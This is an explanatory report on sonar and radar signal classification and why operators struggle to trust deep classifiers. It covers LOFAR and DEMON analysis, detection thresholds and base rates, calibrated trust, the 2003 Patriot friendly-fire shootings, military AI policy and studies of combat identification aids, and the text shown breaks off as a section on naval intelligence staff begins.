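# Explainability of deep classifiers for signal detection, and why operators struggle to trust them

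## Signal classifiers, their operators, and what explanation and trust mean

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that learns from examples which patterns distinguish one class from another. Such networks can identify ships, mines, vehicles and transmitters from sonar, radar or radio signals, work once done mostly by people using headphones and screens. Explainability is the degree to which a person can find out why a network gave the output it did. The person who most needs to know is often the operator, a trained person who watches a sensor display and either acts on what it shows or passes the information on.

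Operators already work with these systems. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that in July 2026, US Navy helicopters near Hawaii dropped sonobuoys (floating listening devices) whose data went to SensorMAX, a Lockheed Martin machine-learning system that helped the crews identify targets. A deep classifier usually gives its operator only a label, such as "cargo ship", and perhaps a confidence score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Signals to Evidence* that such a score does not show which sounds supported the label. The score can also be badly calibrated, so that labels scored at 90 percent are right much less than 90 percent of the time. Xu, Jia and Qin (2025), in *Explainable underwater target recognition models*, regard this "black box" character as limiting trustworthy use wherever the risks are high.

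### One contact, from hydrophone to report

In *Passive Sonar Signal Detection and Classification Based on Independent Component Analysis*, De Moura, de Seixas and Ramos use a recording from a Brazilian Navy submarine to show how sounds from neighboring directions contaminate one another. The submarine's passive sonar only listens, whereas active sonar sends out a pulse and works from the echo. One vessel, with its propeller shaft turning 146.4 times a minute, was at a bearing of 190 degrees. A second vessel was at 205 degrees, and the submarine's own noise came in at 076 degrees.

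*A Survey of Underwater Acoustic Data Classification Methods Using Deep Learning* (Domingos, Santos and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts of the sound a moving vessel makes. The propeller generates the broadband part, which is spread continuously over many frequencies, while the engines and other machinery produce the narrowband part, a set of separate tones. As the sound travels, it bends toward layers of water where it moves more slowly, bounces off the surface and the seabed, and loses its high frequencies faster than its low ones. The same ship can therefore sound different in summer and in winter, or in a harbor and in the deep ocean.

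Hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, turn the pressure waves into a voltage. Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy sonarman, describes what happens next in TWZ's *How Submarine Sonarmen Tirelessly Hunt For Enemies They Can’t Even See*. A processor cleans the signals from an array of hydrophones, and a beamformer sorts them by direction. The operator then sees a "waterfall" display, with bearing across the screen and time running down it, on which a loud source leaves a trace. The display looks a little like a map, but *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality* notes that it does not show how far away anything is, and that the operator has to work this out while also allowing for the submarine's own movement.

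The system computes a spectrogram to look more closely at one direction. It cuts the signal into short stretches, uses a Fourier transform to measure how much energy each stretch has at each frequency, and lays the results side by side in time order.

Detection means deciding whether a signal of interest is present in the noise. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Introduction to passive underwater detection* defines it as a yes-or-no choice about a source in a given direction. Classification means deciding what kind of thing produced a detected signal. Amick splits classification into two steps. The operator first puts the contact in a broad category (sea life, merchant, trawler, warship, submarine) based on an initial impression of its sound, then spends 30 to 45 seconds analyzing the engine, pumps and propeller to confirm or overturn that impression.

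The result goes to a sonar supervisor, who stands behind the operators and can see all their screens, and then to the officer in charge of the approach, usually the captain. The supervisor also uses the raw acoustic data to keep an independent estimate of the target's position and movement, as a check on the estimate the crew would load into a weapon. The people in this chain can question one another. If the captain asks why the contact at 190 is a merchant ship, someone can cite an engine type and a blade count, and someone else can look at the display and disagree.

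### What the operator reads: LOFAR and DEMON

Most of those answers come from two displays. LOFAR, short for low-frequency analysis and recording, is a spectrogram tuned to machinery noise. An engine or pump running at constant speed keeps adding energy at the same frequencies, so it appears as straight lines along the time axis, while the random noise of the sea appears only as speckle. The processing also estimates and levels out the background noise in each spectrum, which makes faint lines easier to see.

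DEMON, or detection of envelope modulation on noise, finds the rhythm of the propeller. A fast-turning propeller cavitates, which means it forms bubbles that collapse with a hiss. The hiss contains no simple tone. *Classification of Ship Radiated Noise from Recordings Made in the Hudson River* (Zucker, Sedunov and colleagues, 2009) compares it to white noise whose strength rises and falls over time, and the useful information is in that rise and fall, called the envelope. The shaft at bearing 190 turned about 2.4 times a second, far too slowly to hear as a tone, but it made a hiss at hundreds or thousands of cycles a second swell and fade at that rate.

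To extract the rhythm, de Moura and colleagues filter the signal to keep only the band in which cavitation is strong, then square it to bring out its changing strength. They then reduce the sampling rate from 31,250 samples a second to 50, which is still enough to show rotation rates up to 1,500 revolutions a minute. A Fourier transform turns the slow fluctuation into peaks. For bearing 190, the tallest peak was at 146.4 revolutions a minute, the shaft rate. They interpreted another peak, at 293, as the blade rate, the rate at which successive blades pass a fixed point.

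There were two more peaks, at 120.1 and 304.7. The first had leaked in from the ship at 205 degrees and the second from the submarine itself. Both lines were real, but a careless reader could have attributed them to the contact and formed a false picture of it.

Avoiding such mistakes takes training. The Royal Navy's basic course in LOFAR analysis teaches students to calculate shaft and blade information, cylinder firing rates and the number of cylinders in a diesel, and to tell engine lines from those of auxiliary machinery. They also learn to recognize torpedoes, including their own side's. The course's stated aim is for analysts to be able to brief the command team with confidence. A companion Royal Navy course teaches students to recognize diesel roar, trawl noise and a rubbing shaft by ear, and to count shaft turns and blades the same way.

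Even a good sonar analyst has reason to want a machine's help. Propeller signatures are often weak, spread over wide bands and buried under other noise, according to *Bio-inspired efficient cyclostationary analysis in machine and underwater acoustic recordings* (2026). *Underwater Target Recognition based on Multi-Decision LOFAR Spectrum Enhancement* (2021) notes that quieter ships also make the LOFAR lines harder to find. Operators rarely have just one contact, either. *Performance during a Task That Simulates Passive Sonar Operator Duties* (Peltier, Guillory and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the job as watching for several sources at once, which vary in appearance and visibility, and sorting each into its category.

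### What changes when a network learns its own features

A feature is a property of the signal that helps to separate the classes. In older automatic systems, an expert chose the features. *The RFML Ecosystem* (Wong, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes the traditional arrangement for radio signals, in which one stage calculates these predefined features and a second stage sorts signals by them. A deep network performs both stages. It receives the raw signal or a spectrogram, and training adjusts its layers until they respond to whatever patterns separate the classes.

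The gain can be large where no expert knows what to measure. Wong and colleagues give the example of telling apart two radio transmitters of the same brand and model by tiny manufacturing flaws. Writing down features for such differences is close to impossible. In sonar, *DeepLofargram* (2019) proposes a network for detecting wavering frequency lines that are too faint to see. Detecting these lines helps an operator, but the operator can't check the result in the obvious way, by looking for the line on the display.

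The two approaches differ in how they represent the contact. A symbolic representation describes it in named quantities, categories or rules that a person can read, such as "shaft rate 146.4 revolutions per minute". A non-symbolic representation consists of the numbers inside a trained network, which have no names or fixed meanings for a reader.

De Moura and colleagues' own classifier is a small example of the non-symbolic kind. It passes 256 values from a LOFAR spectrum through four intermediate units and combines the four results into a single number, which training pushes toward +1 for one vessel and toward −1 for another. Even in this tiny, shallow network, the four intermediate numbers have no names. An operator could print them out (0.62, −0.91, 0.08 and 0.77, say) and learn nothing about the ship, because they are just whatever values the training produced. A deep network has thousands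 or millions of such numbers. The symbolic representation also contains numbers, but its figure of 146.4 refers to a shaft and has a unit, and anyone with a DEMON display can check it.

Domingos and colleagues noted in 2022 that classic acoustic processing was still the first choice for defense and other work demanding a high level of trust. Their reason was that engineers can explicitly account for effects like temperature and depth in the classic methods, while most research on learned classifiers ignored these effects.

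### Hits, misses and the threshold

Every detector, human or machine, makes mistakes. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the four possible outcomes using a radar operator in Britain during the Second World War, who sees dots on a screen and has to decide whether they are enemy aircraft. If they are, raising the alarm is a hit and staying silent is a miss. If the dots are only noise, raising the alarm is a false alarm and staying silent is a correct rejection.

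The two kinds of error are linked. Noise alone usually produces weak evidence of a target, but sometimes produces strong evidence. A real target plus noise produces stronger evidence on average, but the two ranges overlap. The decision threshold, which textbooks such as Hanover College's also call the criterion, is the strength of evidence above which the detector reports a target. For a deep classifier, it is typically a cut-off on the score.

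The table shows one detector at three thresholds. The hit and false-alarm rates come from Claremont Graduate University's *Signal Detection*, a teaching exercise in which the average evidence for a target lies about one standard deviation above the average for noise. The last two columns are calculated from these rates and the base rate, which is the share of all contacts that are targets.

| Threshold | Targets reported (hits) | Targets missed | Non-targets reported (false alarms) | Share of alarms that are real, base rate 50% | Share of alarms that are real, base rate 1% |
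|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 70% | 6.5% | 82% | 4.5% |
| Middle | 77% | 23% | 40% | 66% | 1.9% |
| Low | 85% | 15% | 52% | 62% | 1.6% |

Lowering the threshold from the top row's value to the bottom row's cuts misses from 70 to 15 per hundred targets but multiplies false alarms by eight. The detector itself is no better or worse, and only a cleaner signal or a better classifier can reduce both errors together. The best row depends on how much harm is done by missing a torpedo and by raising an alarm over a fishing boat, which is a judgment that can't be made from the data alone.

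As the last column shows, if one contact in a hundred is a submarine, the operator gets about 21 false alarms for every real target, even at the strictest threshold. It is not irrational for an operator to start taking alarms less seriously under those conditions. But some alarms are real, and the operator needs evidence beyond the alarm itself to identify them. A label alone provides no such evidence, and a score helps only if the operator knows how often contacts with that score turn out to be real.

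### Two ways to explain, and two ways to judge an explanation

One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the classifier has made its prediction. A common kind is the heat map, which colors the parts of an image or spectrogram by their influence on the prediction. *DeepLofargram* includes something similar, a rough map of the pixels that supported the network's decision that a line was present.

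The other response is to build a classifier that people can read from the start. Decision trees are the simplest example. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Learning Applied to Radar Signal Processing* (Lang, Fu and colleagues, 2020) describes them as applying if-then rules that split the data by comparing features with thresholds. A hypothetical sonar tree might check for a shaft line, then for a shaft rate below 150, then for diesel lines, and end at "merchant". The path through the tree is both the computation and the explanation. Zhang and colleagues aim for something comparable with a language model that first outputs the acoustic evidence, then names the vessel based on it.

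A model that is readable by construction can still be hard to understand. If a deep network supplies the shaft rate that the tree compares with 150, the tree is still readable, but the way the network calculates that rate is not. A tree with thousands of branches is also too large to follow in practice, even if it is readable in principle.

An explanation of either sort can fail without the reader noticing. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how well it matches what actually produced the prediction. Zhang and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation is not necessarily faithful. For example, a classifier might label the contact at 190 degrees "warship" mainly because of the peak at 304.7, which is really the submarine's own noise. An explanation that cites the shaft line at 146.4 would look sensible to any sonar operator but would be false.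 One that cites 304.7 would look odd but be far more useful, because an operator who recognizes the submarine's own noise would see at once that the label is unfounded.

Asking operators whether they like an explanation or find it convincing measures only its plausibility. Measuring faithfulness requires a different test, such as removing the cited evidence from the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

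### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See and the usual source on the subject, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behavior, which for a classifier means following its output or overriding it. Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, and Lee and See equate it with the automation's actual capability. They do not see getting operators to trust the machine as the goal.

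Operators' trust in a classifier often doesn't match how much they rely on it, because reliance also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence. An operator with eight audio feeds and no time may follow a classifier they think little of, while another may admire the same classifier and still prefer their own ears. Self-reported trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what operators do.

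Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Lee and See call the ship's case misuse, which overtrust leads to when trust exceeds what the system can do. They call the paper mills' case disuse, which distrust leads to when trust falls short of what the system can do. Raising everyone's trust would therefore reduce disuse but increase misuse.

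The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the classifier is in the case at hand. An accurate overall impression of the classifier is not enough. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that a large change in the machine's capability should produce a correspondingly large change in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust should attach to the particular function in use and the particular moment. The moment matters in one of De Moura and colleagues' recordings, where two vessels are well separated for about three minutes before one closes on the other's bearing and their sounds start to mix, so the same classifier deserves less trust in the fourth minute than in the second.

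To adjust their trust, operators need information about the classifier. Lee and See distinguish three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether that suits the situation), and purpose (what its designers built it for). A label and a score give the operator information only about performance, which takes a long record to judge. At sea, the operator may never learn the true answer. The record can also go out of date. According to Peck, Lockheed Martin says each retraining of SensorMAX takes under five minutes and the update goes straight to the aircrew, so last week's experience may be with a somewhat different model. The best argument for explanations is that they give the operator information about process in the individual case, before the outcome is known, but this only works if the explanations are faithful.

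The question is whether operators' reliance on a classifier matches its actual reliability when its predictions are based on named quantities or rules that people can read. Answering this requires evidence that such classifiers remain accurate and faithful, and that they help their users make better decisions.

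## The Patriot missile shootings of 2003: a rule-based classifier and its crews

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three men aboard. Both times, the crew's screens showed an enemy missile. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft using rules that engineers had written, not a neural network. The shootings are therefore an early test of whether readable rules are enough to keep operators from relying on a classifier when it is wrong.

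A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station. Riggs (2004), who spent time with a battery as a television reporter, describes the inside of the control station in *Blue On Blue*. Two soldiers sat side by side at radar screens, and one used a joystick to "hook" a track (a moving object the radar was following) and start identifying it. A battalion command post, the Information and Coordination Central, supervised several batteries.

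Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to confuse with a target. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where it could mistake aircraft for targets.

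The Patriot system's assigned job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that the system had no role against aircraft. Batteries could, however, fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shooting is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. It was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent when the missile hit.

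The radar measured the aircraft's movement, including its speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The computer compared this flight profile with its stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which also included the lack of a reply to IFF (identification friend or foe). An IFF interrogator sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. This Tornado didn't answer, and its flight profile met the other criteria as it started down toward the base.

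The programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them, in the board's words, "very broad". The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are easy to meet, so they work like a low decision threshold. A high false-alarm rate had in effect been chosen before the battery reached Kuwait, and the symbol on the screen did not show this.

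The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly toward them. They interrogated the track for IFF, got no response, and launched. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor, and fired when the Tornado was 25 kilometers away.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British board gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes, though it measures from the first missile label to the destruction of the aircraft. The board's figure is probably the best, since its members had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries' personnel. Even a minute is little time to question a label while watching dozens of other tracks.

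Crews could easily have counted the missing IFF reply twice, because it was already one of the computer's criteria. A crew who saw the missile symbol, interrogated the track and got no reply might reasonably have felt that they had confirmed the label, even though the label was already partly based on the missing reply.

An example with an invented reply rate shows how much this can matter. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to reply. A missile never replies, so silence is 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft (a likelihood ratio of 20). The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights, a ratio it rounded to 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one. Starting from odds of 1 to 4,000, silence alone raises the odds of a missile to only 1 to 200. Counting the same silence twice would wrongly raise them to 1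 to 10. The flight profile would add evidence, but an operator can't weigh it without knowing what the profile was and how many ordinary aircraft would also fit it.

Several things could have shown the crew that the label was wrong. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A view of the wider air traffic would also have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The measurements might have helped too if the screen had shown them with the location of the air base, since an object descending toward a runway at an aircraft's speed is at least worth checking again. This last point is conjecture, because nobody tested such a display on this crew.

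Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British. Knowing this could also have helped the crew if the label had been something like "unidentified aircraft," but it was irrelevant to a target labeled "anti-radiation missile."

### The F/A-18

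After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they had batteries keep the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier after a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. Riggs's unnamed Army sources say that Echo Battery's screens showed a ballistic missile unlike any false track the crew had seen before. The display showed that several batteries were tracking it, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's own position. The missile also appeared on the battalion command post's screens.

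An officer there, the battalion's tactical director, ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because the system had a missile track and a launcher was available, the order amounted to a command to fire.

Echo's crew did have access to the data behind the symbol. Riggs describes a tab called "track amplification data", which would have shown whether the target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check it.

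Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, then saw the system reclassify the second F/A-18, until then an unknown target, as another ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. They held fire, and the aircraft survived.

This is the closest the public record comes to comparing operators who saw only a label with operators who also saw the measurements. The evidence is weak because it involves only one pair of crews and relies on anonymous sources, and Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. Alpha was also farther from danger, so extra time may explain its decision just as well as the measurements do.

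Accounts also differ on what the first crew's screens showed. A US Central Command report, as summarized in a press account in the AI Incident Database, found that the battery mistook the jet for a missile and that the command post then designated the jet's path as a missile track. Hawley later said that electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track where there was no object. In his account, the interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18 instead of a missile.

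If the computer had misclassified a real jet, an explanation that included the speed on the amplification tab might have exposed the mistake. But if the track was a phantom, the tab would have shown the speed of something that did not exist, and that speed could have looked right for a missile. Exposing a phantom takes evidence about detection, such as which radars had independently picked up the object. The agreement between several batteries and the command post looked like such evidence, but connected systems can share the same error.

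### Rules in the computer, symbols on the screen

Patriot's computer classified tracks by written criteria, so it could in principle have displayed the criteria each track had met, and that explanation would have been faithful. But the crews in 2003 were given only the classification.

They also knew little about the rules in general. Douglas (2003), an Army information paper titled *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, described units' general knowledge of Patriot's "initialization tabular data" as minimal. Units knew little about where these tables of system settings came from or how they affected the air battle. The paper did not specify which settings governed classification, so the finding doesn't prove that crews were ignorant of the anti-radiation criteria in particular. It does suggest that many soldiers operated Patriot without knowing much about its rules.

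The crews hadn't learned about the system's mistakes either. Hawley's 2007 report describes a series of operational tests in which Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and the information never reached operator training. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* describes one such test, in which a Patriot with simulated missiles would have shot down all four F-16s in a formation if the missiles had been real. A crew that knew about this failure and which flight profiles caused it would have had a specific reason to doubt a particular label. But according to Hawley, the culture around Patriot emphasized "trusting the system without question".

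So a classifier can be rule-based and still be a black box to its operators. To use the rules at the console, crews would have needed at least a display of the criteria that a track had met and training in how often friendly aircraft meet them. Researchers have tested separately, on other classifiers, whether people understand the rules they are shown.

A serious objection to giving crews more to read is that they could be killed while stopping to examine every track. Ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for people to control step by step, and Hawley accepts that an attack by many missiles at once would overwhelm operators who tried. The objection is strong for the kind of attack the automatic mode was designed for, but much weaker for Kuwait in 2003, where there were few real missiles and many friendly aircraft.

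### How much the other failures mattered

The British board listed eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss, and Caplin (2004), the minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The loss should therefore not be blamed on an unexplained label alone. The board's wording gives some idea of the factors' relative importance.

The board was most definite about the Tornado's IFF. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form, "would have prevented" both the missile classification and the engagement. The equipment had passed its check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedures for a failed IFF. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode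 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery. The board thought this probably deprived the crew of the information they needed, and may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. The Defense Science Board found more generally that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. In *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Coyle said that tests as far back as the early 1990s had revealed communications problems in identifying friend and foe.

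Training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and gave little attention to recognizing false alarms. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had not been negligent and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That finding is hard to dispute, and it is worrying because it means the operators shot down a friendly aircraft while doing what the Army had taught them.

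Working IFF equipment would therefore have done more for the Tornado than any explanation. But the Defense Science Board said many exercises had already shown that IFF equipment fails, and when it does, a crew needs another way to recognize a mistake.

### Too much reliance, then too little

US Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in the war, and two of them, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft. Measured against all 41,000 flights, those two wrong shots amount to about one in 20,000. The 18 percent figure is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears, but it still understates how often the symbol was wrong, because it leaves out the false labels that never led to a launch. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks.

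Hawley's diagnosis is automation bias, an over-reliance on automation in which people stop monitoring properly and do what the machine recommends. He doesn't put most of the blame on the crews, because designers had automated what they could and left operators to catch the system's errors without establishing whether anyone could do that job. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

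Crews could also stop relying on the system. The day after the F/A-18 went down, Echo Battery's radar displayed 15 ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with its command post. Riggs's sources say Echo had the authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to act. They believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. If so, they were right to hold fire, but a real missile among the 15 would have had the same symbol.

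The officers' trust had moved in the right direction, but it had moved for every missile label together, because the screen gave them little basis for believing one and doubting another. This did not meet Lee and See's requirement of specificity. The Air Force then made a similar change for the whole force by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short for that to be practical.

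Later changes gave operators back some control. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation. Patriot's automatic mode roughly matches level six, at which the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto an action. Weapon Safe roughly matches level five, at which the computer acts only if the operator approves.

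Moving down a level prevents some accidental launches, probably including the one that hit the F/A-18, but it doesn't help the operator decide whether to approve one. Training now helps more with that decision, because instructors encourage trainees to query the system to confirm or disconfirm its classifications, and show them how. Hawley thinks the most important change may be the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right. But he wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

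### What military policy asks of an operator's understanding

Policies written since the shootings require systems that operators can understand, though with a good deal of latitude. The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, provide transparent feedback on system status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

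Feedback on status might have saved the F/A-18 by reminding the tactical director that the batteries were in automatic mode. The requirement would have helped the Tornado less, because the missile symbol was easy to understand but wrong. Those interface requirements do not explicitly oblige a designer to show why a track received its label.

NATO's 2021 artificial intelligence strategy includes a principle of explainability and traceability, which calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The means it mentions include review methods, sources and procedures, along with verification and validation by NATO or its members. Engineers and auditors could satisfy much of this with good documentation that operators never see. The principle covers only AI, and it is debatable whether Patriot's programmed criteria would count.

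British policy comes closest to addressing the operators' problem. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* states that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means for them to do so. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), tells defence teams how to put the ministry's principles into practice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado failed to understand their system's output. But because the policy requires only that people understand outputs "appropriately", each project must still decide how much an operator with one minute to act needs to know.

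Hawley's experience is a reason to judge such policies by what they change on operators' screens and in their training. For about 20 years, US air and missile defense systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. Hawley thought it had little effect and that developers could meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

Over-reliance on AI has also been alleged in a much more recent case, a strike on a school in Minab that killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, in the campaign. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says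 there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and nobody has shown that a classifier made an error.

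## Identification aids that sometimes err: when people rely on them

Operators judge a classifier mainly by acting on its alarms and seeing whether they were correct. When real targets are rare, even a good classifier can look bad to them.

A minehunting sonar might pick up 1,000 contacts, 10 of them mines. A detector that finds 90 percent of mines and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of everything else would flag 9 of the mines and about 50 of the 990 harmless objects. Only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be correct.

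This detector is right about 95 percent of contacts. But most of its correct answers are harmless objects that it doesn't flag, and an operator who works through the alarms never sees those. Its developers may think much better of it. If they test it on 500 mines and 500 rocks, it flags 450 mines and 25 rocks, so about 95 percent of its alarms are right. Its error rates are the same in the laboratory and at sea, and only the share of mines differs.

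An operator's early experience can be even more discouraging. If each alarm has a 15 percent chance of being right, the first ten alarms will all be false for nearly one operator in five. That operator has good reason to doubt the alarms but not the silences, since only one of the roughly 940 contacts the detector passes over is a mine. An operator with calibrated trust would treat an alarm as a reason to look again and put much more weight on a silence, which isn't possible with a single overall level of trust in the detector.

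*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University in Australia, tested whether an aid's false alarms hurt people's performance more than its misses do. The experiment used simulated baggage screening and an aid that was right 95 percent of the time. Contrary to earlier studies, it gave no evidence that false alarms were more harmful. In the mine example, though, operators would meet about 50 false alarms for every miss, so false alarms could still cause most of the harm overall.

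### Telling people how often the aid is right

One possible remedy is to tell operators about the errors in advance. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tried this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, using an underwater mine detection task in which they varied the false alarm rate of an automated target recognition system. The number of false alarms affected participants' response bias (how readily they answered "mine") when they didn't know the rate. When they knew it, their response bias was more consistent and they trusted the system more.

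People trust a machine more after hearing about its faults, possibly because they then expect false alarms. An operator who knows that most alarms will be false doesn't have to conclude, after six in a row, that the machine is broken.

Researchers have also studied reliance on combat identification aids, which help soldiers tell friends from enemies. One design is a small-scale version of aircraft IFF, with an interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. Like aircraft IFF, it cannot identify a friend whose transponder fails. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues on a combat identification aid. Participants who did not know how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it less than those who did.

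Relying more on an aid does not necessarily mean relying on it appropriately. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, cite two studies of combat identification, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) and by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), as evidence of a general sluggishness in which people move their decision thresholds in the right direction, but by less than they should. Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is may therefore bring their reliance closer to the right level, but not all the way.

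People also do not always act on what they believe about an aid. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system brought users' confidence in it closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Bryant and Smith (2011) found something similar in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, a study for Defence R&D Canada, the Canadian military's research agency. Their 24 participants used either an interrogator or a blue-force tracker, which shows the reported positions of friendly units. When the position data arrived late, participants made more false alarms, treating friends as targets. They remained biased toward engaging even when they knew about the delay. Perhaps the warning was too general to act on, since it didn't show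 which friends had moved or where they had gone.

*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a live-fire experiment in which twelve military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired M16 rifles fitted with an identification system. The system was 100 percent reliable in some scenarios and 60 percent reliable in others. Both visibility and reliability significantly affected friendly fire, but neither significantly changed how many threats the soldiers missed. With only twelve soldiers, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect on misses.

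Designers who disclose an aid's reliability also have to choose which figure to give. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested radar image analysts with target recognition aids of varying reliability, and paired each aided block of trials with an unaided one to isolate the aid's contribution. They recommend giving analysts a valid assessment of the aid's reliability, which they define as the percentage of flagged items that are targets. By that definition, the mine detector is 15 percent reliable at sea. A manufacturer could truthfully call the same detector 95 percent accurate, but an operator who applied that figure to alarms would greatly overestimate how many were real mines.

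Even one well-chosen figure may not be enough when an aid is more likely to detect one kind of target than another. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017) gave soldiers such an aid in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*. With this kind of aid, a missing highlight means different things for different kinds of target.

Jamieson told Motherboard, in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, that people don't want to reveal how reliable these systems are because the information is sensitive. The researchers therefore studied how reliable an aid would have to be to help soldiers. That is useful to designers, but soldiers still need to know the reliability of the aid they are carrying.

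### How naval intelligence staff gained and lost trust

Participants in laboratory studies usually use an aid for about an hour. In *Trustable AI*, an article for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), Dorton and Harper instead asked people with naval intelligence experience about systems they had used at work.

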